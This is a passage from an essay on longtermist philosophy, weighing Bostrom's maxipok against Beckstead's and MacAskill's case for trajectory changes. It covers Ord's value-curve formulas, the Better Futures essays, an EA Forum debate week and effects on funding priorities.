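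Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are more optimistic about where ordinary politics would lead. They compare writers who expect small errors to ruin the future with Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism but wrongly predicted a crisis. Markets and democratic governments adapted in ways nobody could have foreseen, and wages rose far above their level in Marx's time. Goldstein and Salib expect the same institutions to keep finding better futures.

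This is evidence that societies can correct mistakes they recognise. It is weaker evidence that they would correct the flaws *No Easy Eutopia* describes, because markets supply what people want and can pay for, and elections reflect what voters already care about. Slavery persisted for a long time alongside both. If Goldstein and Salib are right, keeping liberal institutions could be one of the most valuable trajectory changes available.

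### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

Dichotomy might hold without convergence if value has an upper limit and most surviving civilisations would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily, freely and at peace. Few of us would give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 99.9 percent risk of extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of a better future, however good that future would be.

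But refusing that gamble shows only that the utopia has more than a thousandth of the greatest possible value. To show that it has 90 percent, we would have to refuse a 90 percent chance of the best possible future, which is a less obvious choice. The limit also has to be in the right place. If it is too high, most futures fall far short of it, and if it is so low that we have nearly reached it, the long-run future can add little value and the astronomical waste argument fails.

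It also matters what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, including any distant alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is probably a tiny part of the total. A curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so twice as much flourishing would still be about twice as good. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, we must decide how to combine good and bad things, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two methods for doing so.

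- **Limit them separately, then add.** Suppose that one star system of common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 and an equal amount of suffering is worth −0.5. A civilisation across all 10²² reachable star systems can get at most 1 from its good things. If just one system's worth of its resources produces suffering, its total is at most 0.5.
- **Add them, then apply the limit.** A vast civilisation whose good and bad things balance exactly has a value of zero. Adding one star system of common-sense utopia makes it mostly great, although hardly anything has changed.

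On the first method, nearly every large civilisation would need to be almost free of suffering. The second method gives most futures a value near one extreme or the other, which is closer to what Dichotomy requires. But it has the drawback of that sudden jump.

MacAskill and Assadi add that badness seems to have no comparable limit, since ten times as many beings in agony is plausibly ten times as bad. If common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future, a future that filled every reachable star system with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of such a future could make human survival bad in expectation, and there would then be reason to promote extinction. One forum commenter doubted that so many beings would go on living such lives if they could end them, except where someone creates suffering as a threat. That may make the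 worst futures less likely, but a probability of one in 10²² is very easy to exceed, and the beings in those futures might not be able to end their lives.

### What if one use of resources is far better than the rest?

Some arrangement of matter and energy, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", might produce far more value than almost anything else a civilisation is likely to make. If valorium is, say, a thousand times as good as the alternatives, a future devoted to it is enormously valuable and nearly every other future is close to worthless by comparison. Futures would then fall into two clusters even if value had no limit and civilisations did not converge.

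We have to compare valorium with the things that people are likely to choose, not with all possible arrangements of matter. Almost all of those arrangements are worthless, but that doesn't show that people are unlikely to make valuable ones. Almost none of them are cars either, yet General Motors makes cars because it chooses to.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But a ratio of two is far less than a thousand, and our sense of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi ask whether we would trade ten years as good as the best moments of our lives for three days of the best possible experience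 followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. Three days is roughly a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who refuses seems to think that the best possible experience is less than about a thousand times as good as the best we know.

Humans did not evolve to experience bliss, so other minds might be capable of greater bliss than we can imagine. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are much better than most others, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill think it likely.

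Even if a thousandfold gap exists, it would support a strange version of maxipok. Common-sense utopia would fall into the lower cluster, so reaching it and staying there would count as an existential catastrophe. We would have to steer civilisation towards valorium to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, and preventing extinction would be only a first step. Someone who accepts this defence should therefore put a lot of effort into shaping the values of surviving civilisations.

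### Divided resources and uncertainty

Different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that want to produce valorium control 30 percent of it, the future has about 30 percent of the greatest possible value, and if they control 31 percent, it has about 31 percent. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this kind of division undermines Dichotomy even if convergence is common or the best things are far better than the rest. Individuals may also split their resources between spending on themselves and supporting good or misguided causes.

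The argument holds only if the shares last. Goldstein and Salib doubt that they would, because owners trade and governments can break up monopolies. Standard Oil, for example, once dominated its industry but does not dominate the world's oil today. But trade moves resources to whoever will pay most for them, and those buyers may not have the best values. The eventual shares could still depend on which values people held and how much wealth the people holding them had.

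The forum commenter who raised the point about pooled evidence also thought that division might support Dichotomy. If thousands of groups settle space, their differences should average out, and the total will be hard to influence. Suppose there are 10,000 equal groups and each independently has a 30 percent chance of using its resources well. The share of resources used well will almost certainly be between 28 and 32 percent, and converting one group changes it by only a hundredth of a percentage point. But averaging does not remove the effect of a cause that all the groups share. If better moral ideas spread before the groups separate and raise each group's chance to 31 percent, the expected share rises by one percentage point.

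MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to our uncertainty about whether civilisations converge, whether value has a limit and how good the best things are. When a distribution with two clusters is mixed with one without them, the result usually doesn't have two clusters. In the earlier comparison, removing one point of extinction risk added 1 to expected value, while making surviving futures 1 percent better added 0.8. If we are 90 percent sure that surviving civilisations converge whatever we do, the improvement adds only 0.08. It would then be the better use of money only if it cost less than 8 percent as much as removing the point of risk.

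This calculation assumes that as much is at stake whether or not Dichotomy is true. If the best futures would be far better on a theory that implies Dichotomy, that theory could dominate the calculation even if it is probably false. MacAskill and Assadi accept that this could happen with valorium on some ways of comparing moral theories, but reply that the same reasoning leads to absurdity. A theory on which valorium is a hundred thousand times as good as other things would outweigh one on which it is a thousand times as good, unless it was at least a hundred times less likely, and a still more extreme theory would outweigh both. The expected value of the best futures might then not be finite. This is a good reason to distrust those comparisons, but it leaves open which ones to use instead.

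### Does a rule of thumb need Dichotomy?

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a page on the EA Forum, Cotton-Barratt argues against asking whether maxipok is true or false. He says it is a heuristic and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. MacAskill and Assadi replace it with the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. One exception would refute this claim, but maxipok could still be a useful rule of thumb even with many exceptions.

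Cotton-Barratt also thinks a weaker form of Dichotomy may be enough. In this version, most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best outcomes are themselves existential catastrophes, because they leave the future worth less than 10 percent of what it would otherwise have been. Suppose nine out of ten such lock-ins remove 95 percent of the future's value and the tenth removes 20 percent. If all ten are equally likely, the first nine account for about 98 percent of the expected loss, so people following a rule that ignored the tenth would still focus on most of what matters.

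The weaker view would also change what maxipok implies about the world government. If locking in authoritarian control would cost over 90 percent of the future's value, maxipok would rule out the plan, because the plan would make a catastrophe certain to avoid a 1 percent risk of one. The case counts against maxipok only because MacAskill and Assadi stipulate a loss of 5 percent.

Cotton-Barratt offers the weaker view as an intuition and concedes that a universe split evenly between good and bad uses would be an exception. The flaws that *No Easy Eutopia* describes give the intuition some support, since many of them could eliminate most of the future's value. Lock-ins that divide resources count against it, because the value lost depends on how large each share is. Nobody has estimated how common these flaws and lock-ins are.

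A rule of thumb also has to be usable. Another commenter noted that rival powers such as the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. Cotton-Barratt similarly objects that MacAskill and Assadi suggest other things to work on without showing that people who pursued them would do better than people who followed maxipok.

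## How the debate changed longtermist priorities

Beckstead concluded from the 2013 argument that people who want to improve the far future should take general improvements in society more seriously. He described strategies ranging from highly targeted ones, such as deflecting an asteroid, to broad ones, such as economic growth, help for the poor and education for talented young people. Telling powerful people why the far future matters falls in between.

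The argument for broad strategies starts from how little we can foresee. Researchers can list the largest existential risks and look for ways to reduce each. Smaller trajectory changes are too numerous to handle one by one, and most have effects that nobody could predict. Even when a decision clearly matters, such as how to draft the US Constitution, it is hard to know in advance which provisions to fight for. Beckstead argued that the worse we are at predicting something, the less our plans should depend on specific predictions about it. He suggested improving education, parenting, science and politics, and spreading humanitarian values. In the comments he added freer immigration, the growth of effective altruism and research into how to do research better.

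Beckstead saw problems with both targeted and broad plans. Targeted plans often involve many speculative steps, and it is hard to tell whether they are making progress. Broad plans rely on ripple effects that are extremely hard to estimate. The second problem weakens his own argument, because if we cannot predict the effects of better schools over millions of years, we need some reason to expect those effects to be good.

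Bostrom replied that maxipok does not favour direct methods of reducing existential risk over indirect ones, and called the choice between them "an altogether separate question". Someone who follows maxipok could fund schools because they believe educated electorates start fewer nuclear wars, and someone who cares about smaller trajectory changes could campaign for a single clause in a treaty. Beckstead added a note to the post acknowledging Bostrom's point.

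In 2013, a LessWrong reader suggested how trajectory change might become a targeted project. The reader argued that superintelligent AI was an unusually foreseeable cause of lasting change, so we would influence the far future almost entirely by affecting how people developed it. Much of the later work on trajectory change rests on a similar assumption.

### Strong longtermism

Beckstead has influenced academic philosophy. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) name Bostrom's 2003 paper and Beckstead's dissertation as precedents for their argument. They argue that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future (everything after about a century from now) and does much more good there than in the near future.

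Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-term good is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, so a billion dollars would save 250,000 lives. In their most cautious scenario, humanity stays on Earth for a million years and 10¹⁴ people live in the future. Spending the billion on preventing extinction would match the bednets if it cut the risk by 2.5 in a billion. They also consider larger futures. A 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would by itself add 10³² expected lives.

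Strong longtermism says that effects on the far future matter most. Bostrom and Beckstead agree on that, so it does not settle their dispute. "The Case for Strong Longtermism" takes its main examples from existential risk, but it also covers influencing which of several lasting states a surviving civilisation ends up in.

MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* brought the distinction to a wide audience. One part covers trajectory changes, such as shifts in moral values, and another covers extinction, collapse and stagnation. A forum article, *Past and future trajectory changes*, likewise counts an improvement as a trajectory change only if it is "sticky" and does not work by preventing existential catastrophe. Beckstead had proposed trajectory change as a broad goal that included survival. The narrower usage made trajectory change and survival look like competitors for the same money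 and careers.

### Value as the area under a curve

Beckstead had pictured a trajectory as a collection of graphs. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* reduces them to one, which plots the value humanity produces per year against time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, and the value of an action is the difference between the areas with and without it. Ord cites Beckstead's dissertation and thanks him for early discussions about part of the framework.

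Let *v*(0) be the value produced per year now, *v*(τ) the value per year at the end, *a* the average over the whole future, and τ the number of years it lasts. Ord considers four small, permanent changes:

- An **advancement** moves the whole curve earlier by δ years, so that we reach every later stage sooner.
- A **speed-up** makes progress permanently faster by a factor γ.
- A **gain** adds a fixed amount *g* to the value of every year.
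- An **enhancement** multiplies the value of every year by a factor γ.

An advancement of one year skips a year at today's level. If something outside our control fixes the end date, such as the death of the sun, we get an extra year at the final level instead. The value added is therefore about (*v*(τ) − *v*(0)) × δ. But if a technology we invent will end humanity, faster progress may bring the end forward too. We then lose a year at today's level without gaining one at the final level.

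The table applies these formulas to a future that lasts a million years. Value starts at 1 per year, averages 800 and ends at 1,000.

| Change | Value added | Result in this example | Grows with the length of the future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement, fixed end date | (*v*(τ) − *v*(0)) × δ | 999 | No |
| One-year advancement, earlier end date | −*v*(0) × δ | −1 | No |
| 1% speed-up, fixed end date | (*v*(τ) − *a*) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | about 2 million | Yes |
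| 1% speed-up, earlier end date | −*a* × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | about −7.9 million | Yes |
| Gain of 0.01 per year | *g* × τ | 10,000 | Yes |
| 1% enhancement | (γ − 1) × *a* × τ | 8 million | Yes |
| Chance of survival multiplied by 1.01 | (γ − 1) × *a* × τ | 8 million | Yes |

The last row describes an increase in the chance of surviving near-term dangers, say from 80 to 80.8 percent. Those dangers reduce the expected value of all the other changes by the same proportion, so the table leaves that factor out.

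An enhancement and a reduction in existential risk have the same formula, so the choice between them depends only on which one can raise its factor more, however long or good the future may be. A gain beats risk reduction if *g*/*a* is greater than the proportional rise in the chance of survival. In the example, adding 0.01 to the value of every year is as good as multiplying the chance of survival by 1.0000125.

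An advancement is much harder to justify than an effort to improve humanity's chance of survival. In a million-year future spent mostly on a high plateau, advancing progress by a year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord suggests that a year's advancement might take the entire effort of everyone alive for a year, and he thinks the equivalent gain in safety is far more achievable. The longer the future, the worse advancements compare. This agrees with Bostrom's conclusion that safety matters more than speed, since a delay is an advancement in reverse.

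Gains and enhancements must also be changes that would never have happened otherwise. If someone else would have made a scientific discovery ten years later, making it now is not a permanent gain. Saving something irreplaceable, such as a species or a work of art, is more likely to qualify. Enhancements are most plausible where a society's values are about to become locked in. Preventing human extinction has an advantage here, because nobody can undo extinction later.

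These conditions make Beckstead's broad strategies harder to defend. Better science and faster growth look mostly like advancements, which do not become more valuable if the future is longer. To compete with risk reduction, they would have to make civilisation safer or change something permanently, for example by developing defensive technologies first or by improving the values that later become locked in. Ord accepts that such side effects could account for most of progress's long-term value.

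The framework also requires value to add up across time, which excludes some views on which value has an upper limit. If each extra happy life counts for less as the total number of people who ever live grows, we can't score each year separately and add the results.

### Better Futures

The *Better Futures* essays, which Forethought published in August 2025, make the most direct case for working on the quality of surviving futures. MacAskill puts the chance of survival above 80 percent and the value of surviving futures below 10 percent of the best feasible value. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 percent, removing every threat to survival would add 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80 percent of 90 percent, or 72 percent. MacAskill concludes that the problem of quality is 36 times as large as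 the problem of survival.

If *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is the fraction of possible value that a surviving future achieves, the survival gap is (1 − *S*) × *F* and the quality gap is *S* × (1 − *F*). The quality gap is larger whenever *S* is greater than *F*. MacAskill warns in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) that the argument fails for readers who think catastrophe very likely. With *F* at 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 90 percent for the survival gap to be larger. If the chance of catastrophe were 50 percent, the quality gap would still be nine times as large as the survival gap.

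But we can't infer from the size of a gap what the next million dollars can achieve. Under Ord's formula, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent is worth the same as making surviving futures 1.25 percent better, from 10 to 10.125 percent of the best feasible value. The 36-fold figure instead reflects how far each kind of work could eventually go, since survival can improve by at most a quarter, while quality could improve tenfold.

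MacAskill also argues that a world that narrowly avoids extinction is likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways, so saving it may be worth less than saving an average world. This makes reducing extinction risk somewhat less attractive, especially when the danger is a war between great powers, which is much better evidence of how well people govern themselves than an asteroid on course for Earth.

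The recommended work is more specific than Beckstead's. MacAskill lists preventing people from using AI to seize power, deciding what character and legal rights AI systems should have, governing the projects that build superintelligence, and governing deep space. The series also proposes slowing the period of very rapid AI progress and making some major commitments explicitly temporary. A few items are fairly broad, such as using AI to improve reasoning and collective decisions. But most of the list depends on a forecast that AI will soon make some arrangements permanent, whereas Beckstead's recommendation of better schools would have made sense in almost any century. If the forecast is wrong, much of the targeted work loses its long-term value.

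Even if the forecast is right, it may not be clear what to do. One forum commenter pointed out that giving rights to digital beings might protect them from harm but quickly leave humans outnumbered and powerless. Another replied that a world full of happy digital beings would still be a flourishing one. People who agree that a decision is important may therefore want opposite outcomes.

MacAskill tries to avoid betting on one ideal society by aiming for "viatopia", a condition from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. It would probably combine very low existential risk with a range of moral views, many open options and careful decision-making. This closely resembles Bostrom's suggestion to Beckstead that we aim for a civilisation able to resolve moral uncertainty and find good compromises. The two sides therefore have much in common, though MacAskill may not have taken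 the idea from Bostrom.

Another reader asked why work on better futures looks so different from ordinary efforts to help people and animals, such as developing vaccines. A commenter answered that the effects of most of those ordinary efforts probably fade, while decisions about AI or space might last. This reverses Beckstead's original advice, although both positions come from concern about what we can predict.

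### Can anyone improve the future on purpose?

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum held a debate week on whether the next person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of our extinction or by increasing the value of futures in which we survive. *Existential Choices Debate Week* defined "extinction" as the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life, so an AI civilisation that replaced humanity would count as survival. Most AI safety work therefore counted as improving the future, even when its purpose was to keep humans alive.

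Many voters found this confusing. One told Tremlett, in *Discussion Thread* (2025), that he had ignored the definition. Cotton-Barratt doubted that the question could guide action, because much of the relevant work affects both survival and quality. The final vote is a poor measure of priorities because people answered different questions. The reasons they gave are more informative, and the clearest disagreement was over tractability.

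Several voters accepted that better futures might matter more but thought they would be much harder to bring about. Davidmanheim (2025) argues in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that the far future is too complicated to steer with much confidence, that there is little evidence about what works, and that reliable interventions are hard to identify. Another voter asked for an example of work from twenty years earlier that had specifically aimed at the future and still mattered. Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003 are one candidate, since they still shape research priorities. They show that deliberate work can have lasting influence, but not that it has made the future better.

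MacAskill replies that AI safety and the prevention of engineered pandemics also looked intractable a decade ago, until people worked on them. That is a good reason to fund exploratory research, but weaker evidence that the new areas will become tractable, because he picked two fields that grew, and a field's growth does not measure how much risk it has removed.

A separate problem is that rivals can agree on survival more easily than on values. Ozzie Gooen, who took part in the debate, worried that much work on better futures is close to zero-sum, because if utilitarians secure 5 percent more of the universe, everyone else gets 5 percent less. He also feared that other communities would start to think the same way. Tremlett, who ran the discussion, added that visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad now. These objections apply most strongly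 to trying to win resources for a particular ideal, and less to preventing dictatorship or keeping major decisions reversible, which people with very different values could support.

Survival is also less neglected because so many people agree that it matters. MacAskill estimates that Americans would collectively pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US agencies use for small risks, avoiding that chance would be worth $10,000 per person, or $3.4 trillion for 340 million people. Few people feel as strongly about subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now.

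But wanting to survive does not guarantee that anyone will act, so survival could be badly neglected even if most people want it. Rohin Shah, a commenter on MacAskill's post, argued that people often fail to protect their own interests when that takes foresight. Another commenter described AI development as a tragedy of the commons, in which a lab that holds back cannot stop a more optimistic one from going ahead.

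### Money and careers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote on its blog that he saw no obvious flaw in the astronomical waste argument and gave it some weight. But he did not think it was robust enough to dominate his decisions, because it relied on speculative predictions about a distant future. Funders also had other reasons to support work on existential risk. Preventing pandemics or making AI safer could save people alive today, so grants for this work do not show that a funder accepted maxipok.

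Theoretical work on trajectory changes has received some support. Open Philanthropy funded Ord's chapter, and Forethought employs researchers who work on better futures. But in 2025 MacAskill still described most effort in and around effective altruism as aimed at survival, and said that AI safety and the prevention of engineered pandemics were attracting much more attention and investment than before. He gives this imbalance as a reason for more people to work on improving the quality of the future, so by his account not much money and not many people had moved to that work.

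Beckstead became a grantmaker, first at Open Philanthropy and then in 2022 as head of the FTX Future Fund, which closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The fund's stated interests included AI and biological risks, but also economic growth, relations between great powers and space governance. That mixture of targeted and broad work fits Beckstead's 2013 position. It would also fit a funder who cared only about existential risk and, like Bostrom, thought indirect methods might reduce it best.
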